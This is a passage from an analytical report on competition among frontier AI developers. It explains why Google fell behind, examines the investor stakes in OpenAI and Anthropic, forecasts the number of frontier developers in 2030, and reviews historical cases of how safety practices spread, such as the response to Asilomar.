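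A year after the paper, OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used a transformer. GPT-3, released in 2020, was about 1,500 times as large, and OpenAI began selling access to it that year. Google may still have had the better technology. In April 2022 it described a model called PaLM that beat GPT-3 and other large models on 28 of 29 standard language tests, but the public couldn't use it. OpenAI's lead from 2020 to 2022 was therefore clearer in products than in research.

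### The people who left Google

All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper have left Google, according to Noqta (2026). Several founded start-ups, including Cohere, Character.AI and Essential AI, but none of these companies became a frontier AI developer.

*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* recounts that Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had led Google's chatbot projects, left in late 2021 to found Character.AI. They opened their chatbots to the public about two months before ChatGPT. By 2024 Google valued Shazeer's knowledge enough to pay roughly $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back, and he became one of the leaders of its Gemini models. He left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, announced a move to Anthropic two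 days later.

Ilya Sutskever's earlier departure from Google probably mattered more. He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Brin mentions him when explaining how OpenAI got ahead. By Agarwal and colleagues' rule, OpenAI is a spinoff from Google if Google's AI research counts as part of the same industry. Anthropic is more clearly a spinoff. Its seven founders had worked at OpenAI, several of them on GPT-3, and started the company in 2021. Intel was similarly a spinoff from Fairchild, although OpenAI has so far fared much better than Fairchild did.

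### Why Google did not release a chatbot first

Google had a working chatbot, Meena, well before ChatGPT. Dean told Patel that many employees spent their lunch breaks talking to it during the pandemic. People at Google have since given several reasons for keeping Meena and its successor, LaMDA, inside the company.

One is the risk to Google's reputation. About a week after ChatGPT appeared, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google more than a start-up because users might also lose trust in Google's other products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Brin said Google was "too scared" because chatbots say dumb things. In 2025, Pichai said people would not yet have been "okay with Google putting out that product," according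 to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

Their fear was reasonable. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's first public chatbot, Bard, included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. ChatGPT made many similar mistakes while gaining millions of users. IBM had the same problem when mainframe customers judged the whole company by its personal computers. But companies without a famous product to protect were cautious too. Anthropic also had a chatbot in 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it in March 2023.

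Another reason, according to Dean, is that Google judged chatbots as search tools, and by that standard they were wrong too often. It didn't appreciate how useful they could be for other tasks, such as drafting a note to the vet or summarizing a document. Shazeer added that Google probably needed to see what other companies were doing before it understood how big the opportunity was. This explanation is close to Bresnahan's argument that inventors often don't know what customers could do with an invention. It is also more convincing than the explanation about reputation, because Dean is admitting a misjudgment, while the other explanation makes Google look responsible.

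Outsiders often point to Google's search revenue. Sullivan, in *Could Google have dominated OpenAI?*, notes that answering questions directly would have reduced the advertising Google sells around links. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Google would be slow to give up "probably the greatest business model in the whole industry," and that it could have "smashed" OpenAI if it had taken OpenAI seriously in 2023. Altman is a competitor, and he was talking about Google's response to ChatGPT more than its earlier decision to hold back LaMDA.

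Google's executives don't mention search revenue in these accounts, though they would have good reasons not to. Google hurried to release Bard once ChatGPT was popular, but that doesn't show whether it had held back to protect that revenue. A company protecting its old profits would wait until a rival threatened them, then move quickly, but so would a company that had misjudged demand.

How Google organized its research may also have mattered. It had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Shazeer recalled that Google Brain gave everyone one credit for computing chips, and researchers could pool their credits. This encouraged people to try many ideas but made it harder to put most of the chips into one very large model. Google merged the laboratories in 2023, and the leaders explain why in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Managers now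 assign most of the chips. Shazeer thinks this improved collaboration but also gave people a reason to claim that their projects were going well.

Concern for its reputation and a narrow idea of what chatbots were for can explain why Google didn't release LaMDA to the public, but not why its public models trailed OpenAI's for about a year after Bard's release. Divided laboratories and too little investment in computing power explain that lag better. Search revenue may have contributed to both, but the evidence for this is weaker.

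Pichai also suggested that Google would have launched a chatbot a few months later even without ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with why Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021. According to Mogg, they were discouraged by Google's reluctance to take a chance on their work.

### Google's recovery and Anthropic's rise

Google replaced Bard with Gemini in February 2024 (Liedtke, 2024). It had been designing its own AI chips for about a decade and already ran some of the world's largest data centers, so it could catch up without renting chips or data centers from a rival. Analysts praised its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, and Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" the next month to improve ChatGPT.

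Observers disagreed about how complete Google's recovery was. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported in May that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier. But Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), from about the same time, concluded that Google couldn't keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites an informal survey in which fewer than 1 percent of respondents preferred Gemini for coding. Some Google DeepMind engineers had also reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Anthropic's Claude.

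Both assessments could be right. Google can promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine, browser and phones, much as it once did with Chrome. Programmers choose their tools more deliberately and have cared less about what came with their phones.

Anthropic rose largely by selling coding tools to businesses. By spring 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. It also reached $30 billion in annualized revenue, its year-end target, eight months early. OpenAI then closed much of the gap with GPT-5.5.

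| Period | Leader | Kind of organization |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | University of Toronto | University |
| 2013 to about 2019 | Google, including DeepMind | Incumbent |
| About 2020 to late 2025 | OpenAI | Start-up, or spinoff from Google |
| Late 2025 | Google | Incumbent |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Spinoff from OpenAI |
| Since spring 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google also near the top | Two newcomers and an incumbent |

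The dates are approximate, and from 2020 the table refers to models that the public could use.

### Where the developers stand now

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on an index of benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI (November 2026). On tasks taken from Epoch's own work and graded by hand by its staff, Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable. Google's latest model is Gemini 4.

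Meta is further behind, despite its wealth. On its Intelligence Index, the independent tester Artificial Analysis (November 2026) scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. Meta's score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a second top model it introduced alongside Muse Wonder in October.

Elon Musk's xAI has also had trouble turning computing power into a leading model. Musk founded it in 2023, and it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. xAI quickly built two enormous data centers but, according to Second Thoughts, couldn't make full use of one and was handing it to Anthropic. The International Business Times UK reported that Musk said in November 2026 that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

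The struggles of Meta and xAI are evidence against a simple version of Teece's theory, because they show that owning the right assets isn't enough in AI, though it may be necessary. Second Thoughts counts only five companies that could afford to develop a cutting-edge model, and judges that three of them, Google, Meta and xAI, weren't getting good results for their money.

The leading Chinese developers also include both old and new companies. Moonshot is a start-up, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba was already a giant in online retail and cloud computing. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November and said it rivaled models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

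Second Thoughts puts the conventional estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones at three to six months, but suggests that about eight is more realistic because Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in everyday work. It also argues that Chinese developers learn from American models, so their progress might slow if the American leaders slowed down. These estimates date from the spring, before Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max.

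### What the incumbents own

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the final prospectus to calculate the stakes of its two largest outside investors. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the ownership stakes in OpenAI, and *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports how much revenue Microsoft gets from OpenAI.

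| Investor | Stake | Control | Business with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | Does not appoint the board | $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | No votes | At least $110 billion from Anthropic by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | No votes | At least $121.3 billion from Anthropic by July 2033 |

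Microsoft's figure dates from OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, when the stake was worth about $135 billion, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026). OpenAI has since raised more money, so Microsoft's share may now be smaller. Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic if it converted all its notes, but Amazon has agreed to convert them only while it owns no more than 12 percent.

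Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and their shares in it were worth about $308 billion at the offering price. They also make money by selling Anthropic cloud services, which it must pay for once ordered, even if it doesn't use them. Sales of Claude through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

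Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies are also its competitors. They can see its prices on their platforms, and they may put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic also depends on chip suppliers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of financing from the chipmaker Broadcom, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets.

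These commitments are large even for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. It had $131 billion on hand before the public offering, about a sixth of that amount.

Despite their stakes, the investors don't formally control OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders run it through a single special share. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, slightly less than Microsoft, but appoints OpenAI's board. The investors also need the developers, since OpenAI supplied about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue in that quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reduced their dependence on any one supplier. Amazon now sells OpenAI's models, and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering.

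### Three ways to classify the outcome

**Newcomers have led so far**, by the rule used for the ten earlier transitions. If the older product is web search, OpenAI, the early leader, and Anthropic, which now shares the lead, both count as newcomers because neither had sold a search engine. Google, which invented the technology, didn't lead. Who financed the newcomers doesn't affect this classification, just as Ford was a newcomer regardless of who put up its capital.

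Someone who cares more about who owns the scarce assets could reasonably conclude that **incumbents won**. If OpenAI and Anthropic count as incumbent-backed ventures, as RCA arguably did, every leading American developer is either an established company or backed by one. Google also has a top model, a large stake in a rival and perhaps the biggest audience.

Google's and ChatGPT's audiences are hard to compare, because Google had 900 million regular users in May 2026, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Comparing Anthropic with earlier incumbent-backed ventures such as RCA is also imperfect, because RCA's parent companies controlled it at first, while Amazon and Google can't vote their Anthropic shares. A large return for investors is good evidence that incumbents made money from AI, but not that they decide what the leading developers do.

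**It is too early to say.** OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, so if the test is who leads about 20 years after the first sale, we won't know until about 2040. At the same stage in personal computers, IBM had only just entered the market and Compaq didn't exist. The lead in AI also changed hands twice between late 2025 and spring 2026, so even the early period may not be over.

"Newcomers lead so far" is the best description for forecasting who will control the most capable models, because it applies the same rule used for the historical cases and doesn't assume the lead will last. Incumbents matter more when the question is who could cut off a developer's chips or cloud services.

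Whether AI is classified as a win for newcomers or incumbents has only a modest effect on the base rate. Adding it to the ten transitions as a newcomer's win would lower the estimate for incumbents from 32 to 29 percent, and adding it as an incumbent's win would raise the estimate to 38 percent. But a forecaster who adds AI to the base rate and then adjusts again because OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead would be counting the same evidence twice.

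## How many frontier AI developers should a forecaster expect?

Suppose each of today's three leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has a 90 percent chance of staying at the frontier from one year to the next, and another company reaches the frontier about once every three years. The expected number at the end of 2030 is still three, though probably not the same three companies. This result depends heavily on how often companies reach the frontier, and the evidence about that is mixed.

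### Deciding who counts

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best general-purpose model is the most capable in the world or close to it. A forecaster needs to define "close" with a number.

A forecaster could define the frontier by a fixed amount of training computation. In Epoch AI's data, the first model trained with more than 10^26 calculations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold gets easier to pass every year while the frontier advances, so a count of developers, like this count of models, would eventually include some behind the frontier. A forecaster could instead use a ranking, such as the top five on an index. That works for predicting when a particular company will enter the top five, but not for predicting the number of frontier developers, which would always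 be five.

A time limit works better. A developer could count as frontier if, on December 31, its best model scores at least as high on a preselected index as the best model anyone had released six months earlier. The leading Chinese developers would qualify under the conventional estimate of their lag, but not under Second Thoughts' eight-month estimate. The rest of this section uses the stricter count of three.

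A forecaster then has three things to predict: how many frontier developers there will be, how many of today's three will still be among them, and whether the leader will be a newcomer. The total could stay at three even if newcomers replaced all three current developers.

### A model with two numbers

Let s be the probability that a developer at the frontier is still there a year later, and λ the average number of companies that arrive each year. An arrival can be an older company, such as Meta or Alibaba, as well as a start-up. Then:

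next year's count = s × this year's count + λ

Starting from three developers with s = 0.9, the expected count after four years is:

3 × 0.9⁴ + λ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) = 1.97 + 3.44λ

| Arrivals per year (λ) | Expected developers | Today's leaders among them | New arrivals among them | Chance that the top one is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 30% |
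| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last column assumes that companies arrive at random and that every developer at the frontier is equally likely to be first. Its figures are probably somewhat too high, because a company that has only just qualified may be nearly six months behind.

The number of developers could also differ considerably from the average. With λ at 0.3, there is a 77 percent chance of two to four developers, a 12 percent chance of five or more and an 11 percent chance of one or none. The chance that all three of today's leaders remain is only 28 percent, but the chance that at least one does is 96 percent. These figures are based on the assumption that each company's fate is independent. A collapse in AI investment could remove several at once, so the true range is wider.

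Different values of s and λ can produce the same expected count. If s is 0.8 and λ is 0.6, the count is again 3.0, but only 1.2 of those developers are current leaders.

### What history can say about s and λ

*Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the frontier developers as of April 2023. Three of the four are still at the frontier about 3.6 years later, a yearly survival rate of 0.92. But that estimate rests on a single departure, and rates from about 0.7 to almost 1 are reasonably compatible with the data. The 2023 list also seems to have relied on training compute, so Microsoft's departure may partly reflect a change of definition.

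No company has joined the leaders since then and stayed, but zero arrivals in 3.6 years doesn't rule out a λ as high as 0.8. If xAI counts as having arrived and then fallen back, λ is about 0.28 and s falls to about 0.87.

Predicting which companies will reach the frontier is even harder. The Manifold question listed Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face as the developers that would join the list if training compute grew about tenfold. None of them is at the frontier today, and the question didn't include xAI.

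Earlier industries offer only loose guidance. Five of the ten early leaders in the historical transitions had lost their lead 20 years after the first sale, which implies a loss rate of at least 3 percent a year. But that rate doesn't show how many companies were close to the leader. In AI, the leader changed twice within months while the same three companies stayed near the top.

Shakeouts are a reason to doubt that λ stays constant. Car and tire makers entered by the dozen for years, then entry almost stopped. The base rate for incumbents and newcomers doesn't help estimate λ, because it describes who won, not how often serious challengers appeared.

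### Why few companies may arrive

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, applied Teece's framework to AI in 2024. They argue that patents and secrecy probably can't keep rivals out for long, but that control of complementary assets will leave a few large companies in charge of the underlying models. Start-ups would mostly build applications on top, much as they build apps for iPhones. They list six assets:

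| Asset | How it could keep others out |
|---|---|
| Computing for training | Meta's plan for 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips implied about $10 billion for the chips alone |
| Capacity to serve users | Running a popular chatbot can cost more than training its model |
| Safety and governance | Strict rules would favor companies that already have testing systems and public trust |
| Benchmarks | Developers help to create the tests that buyers use to compare models |
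| Private training data | If courts require licenses for copyrighted material, rich companies can best afford them |
| Feedback from users | More users may produce data that improves the model and attracts still more users |

Computing power is the most plausible barrier to entry, but Anthropic's rise shows that a start-up can rent or finance computing it doesn't own. Azoulay and colleagues say it is too early to know whether user feedback gives large developers a lasting advantage. They expected most of the dominant companies to be incumbents, provided that assets such as computing power and user feedback kept their value.

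The cost of staying at the frontier is rising quickly. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts a frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. He assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year, while the cost per unit falls by 25 percent. Spending on a run therefore grows 1.875-fold each year (2.5 × 0.75) and reaches about $18 billion in 2030. If a shortage of memory chips limits the fall in unit cost to 10 percent a year, a run in 2030 costs $38 billion.

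Matsuoka also finds that a company buying new chips in 2026 pays 3.2 times as much to serve a model as a company whose older chips have already paid for themselves. The ratio falls to 1.9 in 2027, then rises to between three and four by 2030 as the established companies' newer chips pay for themselves. A newcomer can avoid some of this extra cost by renting computing power. Meta and xAI have begun leasing it out, and xAI's customers include the start-up Reflection AI.

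FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-funded new laboratories will first have a frontier model, which it defines as a top-five model or one that experts judge equivalent. Most of the founders came from Google, OpenAI or Meta, so the laboratories resemble the spinoffs that did well in Detroit.

| Laboratory and founder | Raised so far | Median date | 10th to 90th percentile |
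|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | About $8 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI (Misha Laskin) | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines (Mira Murati) | Over $2 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
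| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean) | First round still open | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | About $1 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Together, these dates imply a fairly high λ. Drawing a straight line between each laboratory's 10th percentile and its median gives Safe Superintelligence about a 47 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, Reflection 41 percent and Thinking Machines 38 percent. The other three have chances of 11 to 18 percent. The six chances add up to about 1.7 expected arrivals in four years, or 0.4 a year, without counting Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The comparable figure for the six-month standard is lower, because a top-five model is an easier target.

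None of the six is close to the frontier yet. Reflection released its first model in October 2026, and it scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's index when fifth place required 54. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the new laboratories has a serious model. That is less certain than it sounds, because FutureSearch also mentions a forecast of superhuman AI around 2031, the same year as its median for Safe Superintelligence.

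### How others could still get in

The cheapest way to approach the frontier is to imitate the leaders, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Matsuoka expects the cost of matching the previous generation of frontier models, with the help of distillation and freely available models, to fall toward $5 million by 2030. That would make it easy to stay one generation behind, but a developer would still need something the leaders don't already have to reach the frontier.

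Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the frontier to alarm American officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand (ChinaTechNews.com, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

Open-weight models give newcomers a free starting point. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues found that by the end of that year, 30 percent of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. But large numbers of people kept choosing the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Although the leak made language models much easier to build, it did not produce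 a new frontier developer.

Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, and Meta looked like the obvious candidate. But Meta released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, according to the latest version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies have taken over much of that role, and people have published more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

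Xu and colleagues' mathematical model helps explain why a developer might change how open its models are. Openness attracts customers who learn to work with the developer's models, but it also makes it easier for them to switch to a rival later. When keeping those customers becomes valuable enough, the developer restricts openness. It may loosen the restrictions again once the customers' experience ties them more firmly to its models. A newcomer that depends on another company's open models therefore runs the risk that the company will restrict them.

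Wealthy companies and governments can fund an attempt to reach the frontier. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026 and gave the company priority access to Nvidia's next chips. A British government fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence. Meta's spending hasn't been enough to get it to the frontier so far, but there are enough rich companies and governments that one of them may well succeed.

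A change of method could also make the leaders' experience less valuable. Silver is building systems that learn from their own experience instead of human writing, and LeCun doubts that language models can ever reach human-level intelligence. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive assets may not exist yet. In that case, companies not yet founded could end up in control, though the market would still have only a few leaders.

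An outsider who invents a new method would need a year or two to build a large data center. In 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, and competitors had their own within months. Companies that already have the computing power could copy the outsider's method just as quickly and use it on a larger scale. A new method is most likely to help an outsider if it needs little computing or is hard to copy.

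### US limits on computing for Chinese companies

Chinese developers are the most obvious candidates to join the frontier, but the United States has made that harder. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

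A rule that took effect on November 19 closes much of that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides computing above a set limit to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

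Moonshot reacted within days by abandoning a plan to use chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, had already fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

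Developers would pass the six-month test much less often if they released models more slowly. Suppose Moonshot is three months behind the leaders whenever it releases a model, and the leaders improve steadily. Moonshot would pass the test half the time if it released a model every six months, but only a quarter of the time if it released one every 12 months.

The effect may not last. Z.ai says a new design lets its latest model match others three or four times its size, and a shortage of chips gives Chinese companies more reason to look for such efficiency gains. The rule could also help American start-ups, since Asian data center operators are now looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November.

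### Would automated research lock in a lead?

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to automate AI research. Whether that helps or hurts their rivals depends on who gets to use the automated researchers. Suppose a follower is six months behind and automation triples the pace of research. If both companies have it, the follower can make the same progress in two months, so more developers would pass a six-month test. If only the leader has it, after a year the leader has made three years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from six months of progress to two and a half years.

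*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economic blocs to examine when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it, and better AI gets wider use. Imitation shrinks the leader's advantage in technology, and its advantage in use shrinks as the leader's adoption slows. If computing hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage. For example, if both advantages shrink by 20 percent a year, the product of those rates is 0.04. Two feedbacks of 0.3 give 0.09, so the lead grows, but two feedbacks of 0.1 give only 0.01, so it fades.

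In Sytsma's simulations, the blocs converged in about 20 percent of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent, depending mainly on the length of the head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those extreme cases, 96 percent involved AI progress that sped itself up, though a lead can also last without such self-improvement.

Those percentages depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma sampled the growth rate of the technology gap uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which by assumption gave more than 60 percent of the runs self-reinforcing progress. The ranges for the feedbacks were also wide enough to make a growing lead common.

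Knowledge should spread faster between two California companies than between blocs such as the United States and China, because researchers change employers and a company can rent computing or buy access to a rival's model. But a developer might keep its best research system to itself. Automated research is therefore a reason to put more weight on both very low and fairly high counts of frontier developers. The low counts become more likely if leaders stop selling their best models.

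### What forecasters and bettors expect

Published forecasts often appear to disagree because they define the frontier differently. *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), a page on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows a related forecast from late 2025 of six frontier laboratories at the end of that year, with a range of about five to eight. The forecast of six is double the count used here.

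Metaculus' *Number of New Leading AI Labs* (2024) asks how many laboratories will become leaders before 2030 and within two years of their founding. In November 2025 forecasters gave a 45 percent chance to two or three such laboratories and a 40 percent chance to zero or one. By June 2026 those chances were 33 and 50 percent. Even 33 percent looks high next to FutureSearch's dates, which imply that each of the six laboratories has less than a 10 percent chance of leading within two years of its founding. The 33 percent forecast is easier to defend if a company such as xAI has already qualified.

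Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* defines "new" more broadly. It excludes the big American companies and a few others but allows existing Chinese developers, and it resolves yes if a new lab reaches at least second place. The forecast rose from 60 percent in January 2025 to 90 percent in April, probably because DeepSeek's R1 model attracted attention in between. The top companies in December 2026 are all excluded, so 90 percent now looks too high.

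Betting odds on which developer will have the best model can change sharply within months. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that in December 2025, bettors on Polymarket, a real-money market, gave Google a 65 percent chance of having the best model at the end of June. By late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Google at 12 percent and OpenAI at 9 percent for the end of 2026.

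The odds on outsiders are even less useful. In May 2026, Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* listed 12 companies besides Google and OpenAI, from xAI at 21 percent to Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, at 7 percent. Those chances add up to an expected 1.3 new leaders in about seven months, which is hard to believe. People had bet only $14,247 in total and nothing on Alibaba, so traders had little to gain from correcting a bad price.

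### A forecast for the end of 2030

A forecaster could reasonably keep s at 0.9 and set λ between 0.2 and 0.4. That range fits the recent record and allows for both FutureSearch's easier standard and the Chinese and established companies it left out. The expected number of developers is then 2.7 to 3.3. The chance of two to four developers is about 70 percent, allowing for shared shocks and automated research. Two of today's three leaders will probably still be among them.

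There is about a 20 to 25 percent chance that the top developer will be one that isn't at the frontier today. This is a little below the model's estimate because recent arrivals start from behind. A forecaster who uses a 12-month limit instead of a six-month one should start with a higher count, since several Chinese developers would already qualify.

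## How did safety practices spread in earlier industries when new companies took the lead?

A company that takes the lead from others may not keep their safety practices. The histories of steam boilers, genetic engineering, chemicals and nuclear power offer some evidence about when a practice outlasts the companies that first adopted it. A practice can reach a new company in at least five ways: people bring it from a previous employer, an insurer demands it, a customer demands it, a trade association requires it of members, or a government makes it law.

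| Case | Main channels | Did newcomers take the lead? | Did the practice survive? | Companies that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | An insurer, then an engineers' code and state laws | Yes, in large boilers | Yes, and it became compulsory | Could run uninspected boilers until a law covered them |
| Genetic engineering | Founders, research partners and the threat of a law | Partly | Yes, in a looser form | Faced no federal penalty |
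| Chemicals | Trade association | No | Yes, with mixed results | Kept selling, and cut emissions at least as fast |
| Nuclear power | Peer inspection backed by a regulator | New owners bought about half the reactors, some 20 years later | Yes | None, since every US operator joined |

These four cases can't show how often new leaders follow an industry's existing safety norms, the practices for limiting harm that it expects of companies whether or not the law requires them. The cases are well known largely because the practices lasted. Estimating a base rate would require listing the practices in use before each transition, including those that later disappeared, and counting how many the new leaders followed.

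### What founders bring with them

Klepper thought Detroit's spinoffs owed their advantage to what their founders carried over from former employers. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, examined what founders carry over in a study of 513 Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. Lawyers who had recently worked at another local firm founded 137 of them.

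Phillips compared these new firms with their parents on the kinds of law they practiced and the number of junior lawyers per partner. Firms founded by a name partner, one whose name the parent firm carried, resembled the parent much more than the others did. Firms founded by ordinary partners apparently resembled the parent no more than those founded by junior lawyers.

New firms inherited weaknesses too. A new firm whose parent had recently failed was roughly twice as likely to fail in any given year. Phillips concludes that founders may transfer habits whether or not they are useful. Women's chances of promotion at a new firm were also linked to women's position at the parent firm. How a firm promotes women is closer to a norm than how many junior lawyers it has.

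Safety practices should therefore spread best through founders who used to be in charge of them. This is an inference, because Phillips measured structure and survival, not safety. Phillips also studied law firms, which depend unusually heavily on their people, and suggests that founders' habits may matter less where technology or outside pressure determines how a company works.

### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

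Genetic engineering is a more direct example, because a founder of its first important company had helped start the safety effort. In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that a common gut bacterium might acquire resistance to antibiotics. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger.

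The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories, rated P1 to P4, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. But they bound only researchers at institutions with federal funding, and a university that broke them could lose its grants. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore them. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to cover companies but passed none.

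Genentech followed the guidelines anyway. The biologist Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, founded the company with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. Boyer's convictions may have been one reason Genentech complied. The company also did its early experiments with university and hospital laboratories that had to follow the rules, and open defiance would have strengthened the case for a law.

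The rules also burdened Genentech less than some of its competitors. Its partners built genes from chemicals, and the guidelines were less strict for these genes than for genes copied from human cells. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert, a founder of the rival company Biogen, needed a P4 laboratory for its work on human insulin in 1978 and had to use a British military one.

Large drug companies accepted most of NIH's guidelines but objected to a ten-liter limit on batches and to revealing trade secrets. In 1980 NIH opened a voluntary program that let companies submit their plans in confidence, and it allowed Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly to make larger batches. By then NIH was already relaxing the guidelines, because years of experiments had produced no sign of the feared dangers.

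In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance requiring everyone doing recombinant DNA research in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, rather than leaving companies to comply voluntarily. Biogen later opened a laboratory there, so binding rules evidently didn't keep the industry away.

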